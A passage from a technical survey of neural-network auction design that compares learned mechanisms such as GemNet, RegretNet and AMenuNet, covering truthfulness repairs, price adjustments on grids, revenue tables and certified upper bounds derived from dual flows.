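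Liu and colleagues note that the Bayesian and dominant-strategy conditions give the same optimal revenue for one item, but that with several items the dominant-strategy optimum can be strictly lower.

Wang and colleagues describe a conversion by Constantinos Daskalakis and Matthew Weinberg. Each bidder first competes in a VCG auction against artificial copies of itself, drawn from its own value distribution, for stand-ins with values on a grid. The original auction then runs with the chosen stand-ins as bidders, and each real bidder receives its stand-in's allocation and makes its payment. The VCG prices make honest bidding optimal when the bidder values each stand-in by its average outcome. A different stand-in might have been better against particular rival bids, so the result is truthful only in the Bayesian sense.

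*An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2019) made such conversions faster. It gave two methods that run in polynomial time and lose little revenue, whereas earlier ones needed exponential time in the same settings. Both methods only need to query the original auction, without knowing how it works internally. *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (2020) also preserves the bidders' total welfare. Its method alternates between rotating outcomes among a bidder's possible types and reducing payments until no type prefers another's outcome. According to Wang and colleagues, this method can make a RegretNet auction exactly BIC if the bidders' values are independent and uniform.

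In 2024, Wang and colleagues knew of no such conversion to dominant-strategy truthfulness. The repair by Guo and colleagues now provides one for deterministic one-item auctions, but it relies on Myerson's theorem and so doesn't extend to several different items. No later work seems to provide one for auctions with several bidders and several items.

### Bidders who overlook small gains

There is a case for accepting approximate truthfulness. Balseiro, Besbes and Castro (2021), in *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, point out that real buyers may lack the information, experience or computing power to find the best response. A buyer may also ignore a gain as small as 0.001. Moreover, regret measures what a bidder could gain by lying if it knew its rivals' bids. In the auction where the winner pays half its report, regret averages 1/8, but a bidder who knows only the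 distribution can't gain by lying.

If buyers overlook small gains, the seller can profit. Balseiro and colleagues study one item and one buyer who accepts any outcome within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The extra revenue depends on how sharply the seller's revenue falls when a fixed price moves away from its optimum $p^*$. If the loss at price $p$ grows like $|p - p^*|^\alpha$ with $\alpha > 1$, the best auction gains on the order of

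$$\varepsilon^{\alpha/(2\alpha - 1)} .$$

For a value uniform on $[0,1]$, $\alpha = 2$ and the gain is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. If $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the gain is about 0.01, ignoring constants. That is ten times the slack, while the truthful optimum is 0.25. A gain of this order requires lotteries, because deterministic auctions, such as the earlier example with the slightly rising price, gain only on the order of $\varepsilon$.

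This result assumes that a buyer with several nearly optimal reports picks the one that is best for the seller. The assumption matters a great deal in the example with values of 0.5 and 1, where the buyer pays 0.901 or 0.10 depending on how it responds to a gain of 0.001. The defence therefore requires buyers to report honestly when misreporting would gain them only a little. That is plausible for an occasional bidder, but less so for a company that bids in the same advertising auction millions of times and can experiment with its bids.

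Bidders also differ in how well they can find profitable lies. Curry and colleagues cite Boston's former system for assigning pupils to schools, under which some parents misreported their preferences to get better places while others reported honestly. The city replaced it with a truthful system for reasons of fairness.

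## Learned menus for several bidders

GemNet, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, offers each bidder a menu that depends only on the other bidders' bids, then selects the option that is best for that bidder. By the menu theorem, every truthful auction works this way, so the method does not exclude any truthful auction in advance. But because the bidders choose separately, they may choose the same item.

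### Menus that respond to rivals' bids

GemNet has two neural networks for each bidder $i$, and both take only the rivals' bids $b_{-i}$ as input. The bundle network outputs a list of options $\alpha_i^{(k)}$, each a vector of probabilities of receiving the items, and the price network outputs a price $\beta_i^{(k)}$ for each option. A final option, which training can't change, gives the bidder no items at a price of zero. The bidder receives the option with the highest value of $b_i \cdot \alpha_i^{(k)} - \beta_i^{(k)}$. The menus have 300 options, or 1,000 if there are more than five items. With a single bidder, there are no rival bids, and GemNet becomes RochetNet.

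A bidder can't improve its own menu by lying, whatever the networks' parameters are. But an auction also has to be able to deliver what the bidders choose. The menus are *compatible* if, at every combination of bids, the chosen options $\alpha_i^*$ satisfy

$$\sum_i \alpha_{ij}^*(b) \le 1 \quad \text{for every item } j,$$

and the networks alone don't ensure this.

Suppose one item is for sale to two bidders with values between 0 and 1, and the networks have learned to offer it to each bidder at a price of $0.32 + 0.5r$, where $r$ is the rival's bid. If the values are 0.75 and 0.70, the first bidder faces a price of 0.67 and the second a price of 0.695. Each bidder's value exceeds the price, so both buy and the auction sells the same item twice.

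One remedy, scaling both allocations down so that each bidder gets the item with probability 1/2 and pays half the price, destroys truthfulness. If the first bidder bids truthfully, it gains $0.5 \times (0.75 - 0.67) = 0.04$. If it bids 0.80 instead, the second bidder's price rises to 0.72 and the second bidder declines. The first bidder then gets the item for certain at 0.67 and gains 0.08. Curry and colleagues mention another remedy, letting each bidder's menu depend on what the others have chosen. This also destroys truthfulness, because the others' choices depend on the bidder's own bid.

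### Penalising oversold items in training

GemNet's training loss is the negative of revenue plus a multiple of the average amount by which the bidders' choices oversell the items:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_j \max\left\{0,\; \sum_{i,k} z_i^{(k)}\big(v^{(\ell)}\big)\, \alpha_{ij}^{(k)}\big(v_{-i}^{(\ell)}\big) - (1 - s_f)\right\}.$$

The $z_i^{(k)}$ are softmax weights that stand in for the bidder's choice of one option, as in RochetNet, and $s_f$ is a small safety margin. If two bidders choose the same item with certainty, that profile adds about 1 to the sum.

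This penalty takes much less computation than RegretNet's, because it needs only the choices of honest bidders and no search for profitable lies. With three bidders and two items, a typical run took about 15 minutes, although the best results could take a few hours. Training gradually increases the weight of the penalty until overselling is rare. Wang and colleagues saved versions of the network during training and kept the one with the highest revenue among those with an overselling rate below 0.1% or 0.5%, depending on the auction.

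### Changing prices on a grid

After training, GemNet removes the remaining conflicts by changing prices but not bundles. It first lays a grid over the bidders' possible values.

With two bidders, take one grid point for the rival's values, which fixes bidder $i$'s menu. The procedure goes through every grid point $v_\ell$ for bidder $i$'s own values and works out what the rival would choose in each case. Some of bidder $i$'s options fit with that choice and others would oversell an item. A mixed-integer program then looks for price changes $\Delta_k$ that minimise $\sum_k |\Delta_k|$ and satisfy, at every $v_\ell$,

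$$\max_{k \text{ fits}} \left[v_\ell \cdot \alpha^{(k)} - \beta^{(k)} - \Delta_k\right] \;\ge\; v_\ell \cdot \alpha^{(k')} - \beta^{(k')} - \Delta_{k'} + s_m$$

for every option $k'$ that doesn't fit. Here $s_m$ is a second safety margin. In words, the bidder must prefer some option that fits to all those that don't. To express the maximum with linear constraints, the program needs a yes-or-no variable for each option that fits at each grid point, which marks the best one.

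In the one-item example, suppose the grid points are 0.1 apart and the second bidder's value is 0.7, so the first bidder's price is 0.67. If the first bidder's value is also 0.7, the second bidder's price is 0.67 too, and both buy. If the first bidder's value is 0.8, the second bidder's price is 0.72 and it declines. If the first bidder's value is 0.6 or below, the first bidder declines, so the only conflict on the grid is when its value is 0.7. Without a safety margin, the program would remove this conflict by raising the first bidder's price by 0.03, to 0.70, where that bidder is indifferent between buying and declining.

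With two bidders, it is enough to change the first bidder's prices. In the example, this leaves the first bidder facing higher prices than the second, although the original menus treated them alike. With more bidders, GemNet adjusts the menus one after another. An option fits if it is compatible with what all the other bidders currently choose, with those already adjusted choosing from their new menus. If the others already oversell an item among themselves, the bidder cannot have any of it. After the last bidder's menu is adjusted, no conflicts remain on the grid.

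Each program has a solution because raising the prices of all paid options far enough always makes the bidder prefer to buy nothing. The empty option stays at a price of zero and is compatible with any choice by the others. The seller would then earn nothing from that bidder, so the program computes the smallest price changes that make the bidders' choices compatible.

When the auction runs, the networks compute the menus from the actual bids. GemNet then adds the price changes stored for the grid point nearest to the rivals' bids, and each bidder receives its best option. A bidder can't exploit the adjustment, because GemNet computes all the price changes before any bids arrive and uses only the rivals' bids to select which ones apply. A false bid can still alter the rivals' menus and choices, but those choices don't affect what the bidder receives if everyone's choices can always be granted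 together.

### Values between the grid points

The first bidder's new price of 0.70 removes the conflict at the grid points but not between them. If the first bidder has a value of 0.75, both bidders buy, the first at 0.70 and the second at its unchanged price of 0.695.

To rule this out, GemNet uses a limit on how fast the networks' outputs can change. A network has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if changing each input by at most $\delta$ changes each output by at most $L\delta$. Let $L_a$ be this constant for the bundle network, $L_p$ for the price network, $\varepsilon$ the grid spacing and $v_{\max}$ the highest possible value of an item. Every combination of values lies in a cell around some grid point, at most $\varepsilon/2$ away in each coordinate. The two margins are

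$$s_f = \frac{n\,\varepsilon L_a}{2}, \qquad s_m = L_a\left(m\,v_{\max}\,\varepsilon + \frac{m\,\varepsilon^2}{2}\right) + \varepsilon L_p + \varepsilon .$$

The first margin allows for changes in the bundles. Within a cell, each of the $n$ bidders' probabilities of getting an item can grow by at most $\varepsilon L_a/2$. If these probabilities sum to at most $1 - s_f$ at the grid point, their sum stays at most 1 throughout the cell. The second margin allows for changes in preferences, so an option that is worse than the best one by $s_m$ at the grid point can't become better than it within the cell.

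To keep the margins small, Wang and colleagues divide the weights in each layer of the networks by the layer's largest singular value, which limits how much the layer can amplify a change in its input. $L_a$ is then often between 0.00001 and 0.0001. The bundles therefore barely depend on the rivals' bids, which affect a bidder's menu almost entirely through the prices. The menu can still adapt to those bids, because the price network can make any unwanted bundle too expensive to buy.

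In the example, the bundles are constant and prices change half as fast as bids, so a spacing of 0.1 gives $s_m = 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15$. At a value of 0.7, the first bidder must prefer buying nothing by 0.15, which raises its price to 0.85. The higher price also removes the conflict between grid points, but it reduces revenue. When the first bidder's value is between 0.76 and 0.85, neither bidder buys, although the first bidder would have bought the item for 0.67 under the original menu. With a spacing of 0.01, the margin shrinks to 0.015 and the new price is about 0.77.

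The published proof unnecessarily requires each bidder's best option to beat *every* other option by at least $s_m$ at every grid point, including options that cause no conflict. No menu can satisfy this if a bidder's choice ever changes from one grid point to the next. A step of $\varepsilon$ in one item's value changes the difference between two options by at most $\varepsilon$, but the difference would have to change by at least $2\varepsilon$ for the bidder to switch. A finer grid doesn't help, since both amounts shrink together. Bidders do switch in the auctions that Wang and colleagues report, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them.

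A weaker condition is enough, namely that at each grid point no item is oversold whichever options the bidders pick within $s_m$ of their best ones. The bidders' choices elsewhere in the cell are always among these options, so they can't oversell an item either. For additive bidders with three or more items, the last term of $s_m$ also has to grow with the number of items, because all the values can shift at once. On a fine grid, these corrections should change prices only slightly. Without them, items might occasionally be oversold, though the menus would still give bidders no reason to lie.

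### Computing time

For two additive bidders and two items with uniform values, Wang and colleagues used a grid of $100 \times 100$ points for each bidder, which means 10,000 programs. They added four shortcuts one at a time:

| Shortcuts in use | Programs | Yes-or-no variables per program | Seconds per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 548,866 | 9,771 |
| Skip rival values that cause no conflict | 3,527 | 548,866 | 9,771 |
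| Also keep most choices that already fit | 3,527 | 38,312 | 629 |
| Also allow only price increases | 3,527 | 373 | 2.9 |
| Also use wider cells where possible | 3,527 | 28 | 1.1 |

The figures for variables and seconds are averages. Solving the programs one after another would take about three years without the shortcuts and about an hour with all four.

The second shortcut requires the bidder to keep its current choice at 95% of the grid points where that choice already fits. This takes only linear constraints and no yes-or-no variables. If the program has no solution, the method lowers the percentage until a solution exists.

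The third shortcut works because, at any given value, more than 99% of the options typically cost more than they are worth to the bidder. If prices can only rise, those options stay unattractive and the program can ignore them. Ruling out price cuts loses little revenue; in an auction with three bidders and two items, allowing price cuts raised revenue only from 5.0207 to 5.0271.

The fourth shortcut uses wider cells where the best option leads by a large amount. In one illustration, it removed 95% of the grid points.

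All this depends on training having already removed most conflicts. Wang and colleagues considered whether mixed-integer programs could design the whole auction without a neural network. The programs would then also have to solve for all bidders' bundles at once, so they would contain products of unknowns and take far longer to run.

The number of grid points still grows exponentially. With $k$ levels per value, each bidder's menu needs up to $k^{m(n-1)}$ programs. For two items and 100 levels, adding a third bidder raises this limit from 10,000 to 100 million. Larger auctions therefore need coarser grids, which require wider margins.

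The experiments cover up to eight bidders and up to ten items, but not in the same auction. The auction with eight bidders had two items, each with only two possible values, and the one with ten items had two unit-demand bidders. With additive bidders and continuous values, the largest auction had three bidders and five items. GemNet handles only additive and unit-demand bidders.

### Recovering Yao's optimal auctions

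In 2024, the only known optimal auctions for several bidders and several items were Andrew Yao's, so Wang and colleagues used them as a test. There are two items and $n$ bidders, and each bidder values each item at $a$ with probability $p$ and at a higher value $b$ otherwise. All the tests used $a = 3$ and $p = 0.3$. A simple auction sells each item only at the price $b$, to a bidder who values it at $b$, and earns $2(1 - p^n)\,b$ on average. Yao's optimal auction sometimes also sells to bidders with the lower value.

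The table compares revenues for two bidders.

| $b$ | Selling only at price $b$ | AMenuNet | GemNet before price changes | GemNet after price changes | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12.7400 | 10.2852 | 12.7077 | 12.7400 | 12.7400 |
| 5 | 9.1000 | 8.1416 | 9.1435 | 9.1504 | 9.1504 |
| 4 | 7.2800 | 7.0697 | 7.4735 | 7.4774 | 7.4774 |
| 3.5 | 6.3700 | 6.5349 | 6.7186 | 6.7221 | 6.7221 |

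GemNet matched the optimum in all four cases. In the tests with more bidders, where $b$ was 4, it also matched the optimum for three and eight bidders, and for five it earned 7.9830 against an optimum of 7.9840. Those tests are easier because someone almost always has the higher value. With five bidders, selling only at price 4 earns 7.9806.

The price changes increased revenue here. For $b = 7$, the network had found the optimal allocation, but its prices were not exact, and the adjustment corrected them.

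AMenuNet's low figures are weak evidence about the limits of affine maximizers. An auction that sells only at price $b$ is an affine maximizer, with a boost of just under $b$ for each unsold item. AMenuNet earned less than this auction in three of the four cases, so in those cases its training must have stopped at a poor auction.

Each bidder in these tests has only four possible pairs of values. A small grid includes them all, so the tests don't cover values between grid points, and a linear program could solve the same problems. The continuous-value auction that Okada and Mikami solved would be a more demanding test of the full method.

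### How far GemNet overcomes the trade-off

With GemNet, the difficulty is ensuring feasibility rather than truthfulness. This is progress because raising prices can remove overselling, while no known method fully removes the regret left in a RegretNet auction with several bidders and items.

Curry and colleagues, whose survey shares authors with GemNet, think a network that didn't need the repair would probably require new theorems about which auctions are truthful, given that bidders' values are restricted. These theorems would have to describe menus that are compatible from the start.

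The repair also minimises the total change in prices rather than directly maximising revenue, so a change to an option that many bidders buy counts no more than the same change to one that hardly anyone buys. Training may also miss the optimum, as Jiang and colleagues stress.

With one item, a learned auction can avoid conflicting offers by learning the winner first, as in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*. Each bidder's price is then the lowest bid it could win with, and the offers can't conflict as long as raising a winning bid never makes it lose. With several different items, no similarly simple rule derives prices from an allocation.

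### Later menu methods

None of the menu methods published in 2025 and 2026 seems to go beyond GemNet for several bidders competing for several items. These methods extend learned menus in other directions.

*BundleFlow* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2025) handles up to 150 items and one bidder with *combinatorial* values, where a bundle can be worth more or less than the sum of its items. A menu option for such a bidder has to give probabilities for whole bundles, because probabilities for single items can be ambiguous. A probability of 1/2 for a left shoe and 1/2 for a right shoe could mean a coin toss between the pair and nothing, or between the two single shoes. With $m$ items, there are $2^m$ bundles.

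BundleFlow represents each option by a few weighted starting points in $m$-dimensional space. A differential equation,

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \varphi(t, s),$$

moves each point $s$ towards a vector of zeros and ones, which stands for a bundle. Training has two stages. The first teaches a neural network a function $\varphi$ that can carry points to any of the bundles. The second holds $\varphi$ fixed and adjusts the starting points, weights and prices to raise revenue. Each option is then a lottery over a small number of bundles, so the auction can compute the bidder's utility exactly and stays truthful.

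In simulated auctions with 50 to 150 items, BundleFlow earned 1.11 to 2.23 times as much as simpler menus, such as one that offers only the full set of items. Lotteries were essential to these gains. When each option could contain only one bundle instead of two, revenue fell by up to 52.7%.

The training method could be extended to several bidders as GemNet's was, by adding rivals' bids as an input and penalising overselling. However, the grid of values used for the price changes would be too large. With ten items, a bidder has a separate value for each of 1,023 bundles, so even two levels per value would give $2^{1023}$ grid points.

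Menus for several bidders need no repair if each bidder buys something different. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents such an auction for advertising in chatbots, with any number of advertisers. The platform finds and amplifies units inside a language model that are associated with an advertiser's brand, making the model more likely to recommend that brand. Each advertiser's menu lists numbers of units to amplify, at prices that a network computes from the other advertisers' bids. All advertisers can have what they choose because each buys an effect on its own brand.

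The auction is truthful if an advertiser's benefit doesn't depend on how much its rivals buy. Yun and colleagues found little interference between brands. But their system scales the amplified signals back to their original overall strength, so one advertiser buying heavily might weaken the effect for another. An advertiser could then gain by overbidding to raise its rivals' prices, as in the example where the auction scaled allocations down.

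Learned menus can also oversell when there are no payments. *MenuNet* (Sun and Yokoo, 2026), which is unrelated to the earlier MenuNet for auctions, uses a network to assign students to schools. For each student, the network uses the other students' preferences to set the probability that each school will be available. The student gets their most preferred available school, so an honest ranking is best. But too many students may end up at a popular school, and there are no prices to raise to reduce demand. The model lets schools exceed their target sizes up to a limit, and it relies on training to keep enrolment within that limit.

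## Revenue of the approaches compared, with upper bounds on the optimum

For two additive bidders and two items, with all values uniform on $[0,1]$, a separate Myerson auction for each item earns 0.833 in total. No truthful, individually rational auction can earn more than 0.892, so a better auction could raise revenue by at most 7%. Good design can add more revenue in larger auctions, but nobody has computed a useful upper bound for most of them.

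### Published revenues

In the table, "3×10" means three additive bidders and ten items. All values are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, and revenue is the average when everyone bids honestly.

| Auction | 2×2 | 3×2 | 2×5 | 5×5 | 3×10 | Measured regret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Myerson auctions | 0.833 | 1.063 | 2.083 | 3.359 | 5.313 | 0 | exact calculation |
| All items as one bundle | 0.839 | – | – | – | 5.009 | 0 | Curry and colleagues |
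| Lottery AMA | 0.868 | – | 2.235 | 2.853 | 5.345 | 0 | Curry and colleagues; Duan and colleagues |
| Best mixed bundling auction with reserve prices | 0.871 | – | – | – | – | 0 | Curry and colleagues |
| AMenuNet | 0.863 | – | 2.277 | 3.392 | 5.590 | 0 | GemNet's tests (2×2); Duan and colleagues |
| GemNet | 0.876 | 1.079 | 2.310 | – | – | 0 | Jiang and colleagues; GemNet's tests (2×5) |
| RegretNet | 0.878 or 0.908 | 1.111 | 2.339 | 3.426 | 5.541 | up to 0.005 | Curry and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues; Duan and colleagues |
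| ALGNet | 0.879 | – | – | – | 5.562 | 0.0006 (2×2), 0.002 (3×10) | Curry and colleagues |
| RegretFormer | – | – | – | – | 5.745 | budget of 0.01% of revenue | Ivanov and colleagues |
| CITransNet | – | – | 2.379 | 3.476 | 5.919 | below 0.005 | Duan and colleagues |
| Certified upper bound | 0.892 | 1.120 | none | none | none | – | Jiang and colleagues |

RegretNet's two figures for the smallest auction come from different training runs. The 2019 run earned 0.878 with regret below 0.001, and the later one earned 0.908 with regret of about 0.001. In GemNet's tests, 0.908 is the better of the RegretNet and RegretFormer results, so it may belong to RegretFormer.

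Small differences within a column mean little. When two items are auctioned separately to two bidders, revenue has a standard deviation of about 0.36 across value profiles, so an average over 100,000 profiles has a standard error of about 0.001. For separate auctions in the 2×5 case, Duan and colleagues measured revenue of 2.0755, while the theoretical value is 2.0833.

Only the rows with zero regret show revenue that a seller can expect to collect. The figures for RegretNet, ALGNet, RegretFormer and CITransNet assume that bidders tell the truth even when they could profit by lying. For revenue of 5.541 and regret of 0.002, Nisan's conversion for a single buyer would guarantee only 5.33, barely more than separate auctions earn. With several bidders, even that guarantee doesn't hold.

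### Why affine maximizers earn less

An AMA may earn less than another method in the table because AMAs can't express the best auction or because training stopped at a poor AMA. The other method's figure may also be too high, because it is calculated as if bidders were honest in an auction where they can gain by lying.

Tests with a single buyer help separate these causes. With one buyer, a large enough AMA can approximate any truthful auction, so a shortfall suggests a problem with training. Duan and colleagues tested a buyer whose values for two items are uniform on $[4,7]$ and $[4,16]$. The optimum is 9.781. AMenuNet earned 9.622, and the lottery AMA earned 9.314, which is 4.8% below the optimum. In a second test, where high values are rare, the optimum is 0.1706. The lottery AMA fell 9.5% short, while AMenuNet came within 0.3%. RegretNet earned 0.1732, which is 1.5% above the most a truthful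 auction can earn.

Training also explains much of the lottery AMA's shortfall with several bidders. With three bidders and ten items, it earned 0.196 less than RegretNet, and Curry and colleagues thought the most likely reason was AMAs' limited expressiveness. A year later AMenuNet, another AMA, earned 0.049 more than RegretNet. AMenuNet used a shorter menu than the lottery AMA and still earned 5.587 with all bidder weights fixed at 1, so the lottery AMA could have represented an auction that earned 4.5% more than the one it found. Replacing AMenuNet's transformer with a plain network reduced revenue to 5.026, less than separate auctions earn.

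With five bidders and five items, the lottery AMA earned 2.853, less than the 3.333 earned by the VCG auction, an AMA that needs no training. Curry and colleagues had similar trouble with five bidders and ten items, where several attempts failed to beat separate auctions. Duan and colleagues give no AMenuNet result for that size in their main comparison, but a seller could divide the ten items into two groups of five and run AMenuNet's 5×5 auction on each. Bidders with additive values would still have no reason to lie. Revenue would be 6.783, compared with 6.719 from separate auctions and the 6.749 that RegretNet earned in tests by Rahme and colleagues.

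The remaining lead of the characterisation-free methods is harder to explain. With three bidders and ten items, CITransNet earned 0.33 more than AMenuNet, about 66 times the stated limit on CITransNet's regret. Regret could still account for a large part of this lead, because in the single-buyer test with two uniform items, RegretNet exceeded the known optimum by more than 30 times its measured regret. Later searches also found that RegretFormer's regret in auctions of this size was far higher than originally reported. In ten auctions with public information about the bidders and items, AMenuNet's revenue ranged from 4.9% below CITransNet's to 0.4% above it.

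Enforcing truthfulness can remove the advantage of a flexible network. For one item and correlated bidders, *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* found that a verified truthful variant of RegretNet fell on average 2.7% short of an upper bound on the optimal revenue, and sometimes earned less than simple hand-designed auctions. The paper's own networks fell 0.26% short of the bound.

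GemNet is a better standard for measuring the expressiveness of AMAs because, as in an AMA, bidders can't gain by lying about their values. It earned 1.4% more than AMenuNet with two bidders and five items. With two items, it earned about 0.6% more than the best mixed bundling auction with reserve prices, whose parameters Pingzhong Tang and Tuomas Sandholm optimised exactly. Some of these small leads may still come from better training.

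GemNet's reported revenue of 3.124 with three bidders and five items looks doubtful. AMenuNet earned 2.801 in the same setting. Running GemNet's auction twice would sell ten items for 6.247, well above every figure in the 3×10 column, including those that regret may inflate. Either all the other methods are far from the optimum with ten items, or the 3.124 is too high.

### Upper bounds from multipliers

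Training can only show that a certain revenue is possible. To show that no truthful auction earns more than some amount, Jiang and colleagues work on the dual problem, as Hashimoto and colleagues did for a single buyer.

Take one buyer and one item, with a value of 1/2 or 1, each equally likely. Let $x_L$ and $p_L$ be the probability of getting the item and the payment after a report of 1/2, and $x_H$ and $p_H$ the same after a report of 1. A buyer with value 1 must not gain by reporting 1/2, and a buyer with value 1/2 must not lose by taking part:

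$$x_H - p_H - x_L + p_L \ge 0, \qquad \tfrac12 x_L - p_L \ge 0 .$$

Multiply the truthfulness condition by 1/2 and the participation condition by 1, then add both to expected revenue. Neither addition can lower the total, so

$$\tfrac12 p_H + \tfrac12 p_L \;\le\; \tfrac12 p_H + \tfrac12 p_L + \tfrac12\,(x_H - p_H - x_L + p_L) + \left(\tfrac12 x_L - p_L\right) = \tfrac12 x_H \;\le\; \tfrac12 .$$

All the payments have cancelled. No truthful auction can earn more than 1/2, and a price of 1 earns exactly that.

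The cancellation depends on the multipliers. If both were 1/2, the right-hand side would still contain $\tfrac12 p_L$. Once the conditions have become part of the objective, nothing else limits that payment, so there would be no bound. In general, fix the rivals' values and let $\lambda(u,w)$ be the multiplier on the condition that a bidder with values $u$ doesn't gain by reporting $w$, where $w = \varnothing$ means staying out. With $f(u)$ for the probability of the profile, the payments cancel if, for every $u$,

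$$\sum_{w} \lambda(u,w) + \lambda(u,\varnothing) \;=\; f(u) + \sum_{w} \lambda(w,u).$$

This is *flow conservation*. The total flow out of each value vector $u$ must equal its own probability plus the flow it receives from other vectors. In the example, the value 1 sends its probability of 1/2 to the value 1/2, which adds its own probability of 1/2 and sends a total of 1 to the exit.

What remains after the cancellation is a virtual value for each bidder and item $j$,

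$$\Phi_j(u) = u_j - \frac{1}{f(u)} \sum_{w} \lambda(w,u)\,(w_j - u_j),$$

and revenue is at most the average of the highest virtual value for each item, counting negative ones as zero:

$$\text{revenue} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_v\left[\sum_j \max\left\{0,\ \max_i \Phi_{ij}(v)\right\}\right].$$

In the example, $\Phi(1) = 1$ and $\Phi(\tfrac12) = 0$, which gives the bound of 1/2 again. Myerson's virtual value plays the same role for one item. With several items, each bidder's virtual values also depend on the rivals' values and on the choice of flow. The best flow gives exactly the optimal revenue on the grid, and any other valid flow gives a higher but still correct bound.

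### Building flow conservation into a network

A tiny violation of flow conservation invalidates the bound, so Jiang and colleagues don't let a network output the multipliers directly. Their network takes the rivals' values and outputs probabilities, as if each junction sent its flow onwards at random. $\Pi(u,w)$ is the share that $u$ sends to $w$, and the share that goes to the exit is always at least a small $\varepsilon$. If the vector $\nu$ lists the probabilities $f(u)$, the total flow $\mu$ through the junctions solves

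$$\mu = \nu + \Pi^{\top}\mu, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu = (I - \Pi^{\top})^{-1}\nu .$$

The solution exists because some flow leaves at every junction. Setting $\lambda(u,w) = \mu(u)\,\Pi(u,w)$ then conserves flow for any network parameters, so gradient descent can lower the bound without a penalty term. The bound is still valid if training is poor, but it is looser.

During training, the program estimates the bound from random profiles. To certify the result, it sums the exact contributions of all profiles on the grid.

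### From the grid to continuous values

The grid problem rounds every value up, so it overstates what the bidders are willing to pay. For one buyer with a value uniform on $[0,1]$, rounding up to 1/2 or 1 gives the example above and a bound of 0.5, although the true optimum is 0.25. *Lifting* corrects much of this error for uniform values.

Every grid point $w$ represents a cell of values $v$ just below it. The lifted flow copies the grid flow, so that each $v$ sends flow only to points at the same position within other cells. The distances between sender and receiver stay the same, and because the distribution is uniform, so do the relative probabilities. The virtual value therefore falls by exactly the amount of the rounding:

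$$\Phi_{ij}(v) = \Phi_{ij}(w) - (w_{ij} - v_{ij}).$$

For the one buyer, lifting reduces the bound from 0.5 to 0.375. The lifted bound is 0.275 with ten levels and 0.255 with 50.

The published proof for continuous values instead spreads each flow evenly over the receiving cell, but this equation doesn't hold for such flows. Matching positions, as the paper does when it moves from one grid to a finer one, fixes the proof and leaves the bounds unchanged.

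For two bidders and two items, the bounds fall as follows:

| Levels per value | Exact optimum on the grid | Learned bound on the grid | Lifted bound for continuous values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | 1.1861 |
| 4 | 1.2275 | 1.2276 | 1.0422 |
| 10 | 1.0212 | 1.0234 | 0.9437 |
| 25 | – | 0.9433 | 0.9117 |
| 50 | – | 0.9082 | 0.8919 |

Linear programming, which supplied the exact optima, became too expensive at 12 levels.

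With two bidders, GemNet's revenue of 0.876 is within 1.8% of the final bound. With three, its revenue of 1.079 is within 3.7% of the bound of 1.120. The true gaps are probably smaller. Going from 25 to 50 levels lowered the two-bidder bound by 0.020, more than the remaining gap of 0.016, so a finer grid would probably lower that bound again. For one buyer and two items, where the optimum is 0.549, the lifted bound fell from 0.558 with 50 levels to 0.552 with 200.

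Lifting in this form requires a uniform distribution. For other distributions, Jiang and colleagues prove that the grid bound plus a correction is valid, but the correction can be too large to be useful. For one buyer, one uniform item and ten levels, a flow that moves everything from each value to the next lower level needs a correction of 0.45, while the optimum is 0.25. They therefore report only the grid bounds for a Beta(1,2) distribution, which makes low values more likely. These bounds are 0.588 for two bidders and two items and 0.760 for three bidders, compared with GemNet's 0.558 and 0.733. At this grid size, the grid bounds don't certify anything about continuous values.

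### Where RegretNet exceeds the limit

In auctions where each value has only two levels, revenue can be compared with the exact optimum instead of an upper bound. The dual network reproduced Yao's optimal revenues to four decimal places in all seven cases tested.

Liu and colleagues derived a formula that explains these numbers and covers any number of bidders and items. Suppose two bidders value each of two items at 3 with probability 0.3 and at 4 otherwise. An item that at least one bidder values at 4 contributes 4, which adds up to 7.28 on average for the two items. An item that both bidders value at 3 has a virtual value that depends on the other item:

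- If exactly one bidder values the other item at 4, the virtual value is 1.833. This case contributes $0.0756 \times 1.833 \approx 0.139$.
- If both bidders value the other item at 4, the virtual value is 0.667, which contributes $0.0882 \times 0.667 \approx 0.059$.
- If both bidders value the other item at 3 as well, the virtual values are negative and the seller keeps both items.

The total is 7.477. The table compares RegretNet's revenue in the tests by Jiang and colleagues with this optimum, the other two-level optima and the two certified bounds. Each two-level auction has two items, a lower value of 3 with probability 0.3, and the higher value shown in the table.

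| Auction | Limit for truthful auctions | RegretNet's revenue | Difference | Measured regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, uniform values | 0.892 (bound) | 0.908 | +1.8% | 0.001 |
| 3 bidders, uniform values | 1.120 (bound) | 1.111 | −0.8% | 0.002 |
| 2 bidders, higher value 7 | 12.7400 | 12.8052 | +0.5% | 0.010 |
| 2 bidders, higher value 5 | 9.1504 | 9.1738 | +0.3% | 0.008 |
| 2 bidders, higher value 4 | 7.4774 | 7.5017 | +0.3% | 0.005 |
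| 2 bidders, higher value 3.5 | 6.7221 | 6.6799 | −0.6% | 0.009 |
| 3 bidders, higher value 4 | 7.8309 | 7.8370 | +0.1% | 0.038 |
| 5 bidders, higher value 4 | 7.9840 | 7.9980 | +0.2% | 0.040 |
| 8 bidders, higher value 4 | 7.9996 | 8.0000 | below 0.01% | 0.036 |

With two bidders and uniform values, RegretNet's revenue exceeds the optimum by at least 16 times its measured regret. This holds only for the training run that earned 0.908, and it depends on the lifting, since the grid bound before lifting was 0.9082, slightly above that revenue. The 2019 run earned 0.878, which is below the upper bound but may still exceed the optimum. With three bidders, the revenue of 1.111 may also exceed the optimum, which is between 1.079 and 1.120.

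Regret can't fully explain the reported revenue of 7.9980 for five bidders. The two items are together worth only 7.9951 on average to the bidders who value them most, and an individually rational auction can't collect more than that on average, even if bidders have an incentive to misreport their values. Perhaps the test sample contained unusually few low values by chance.

### What affine maximizers can be losing

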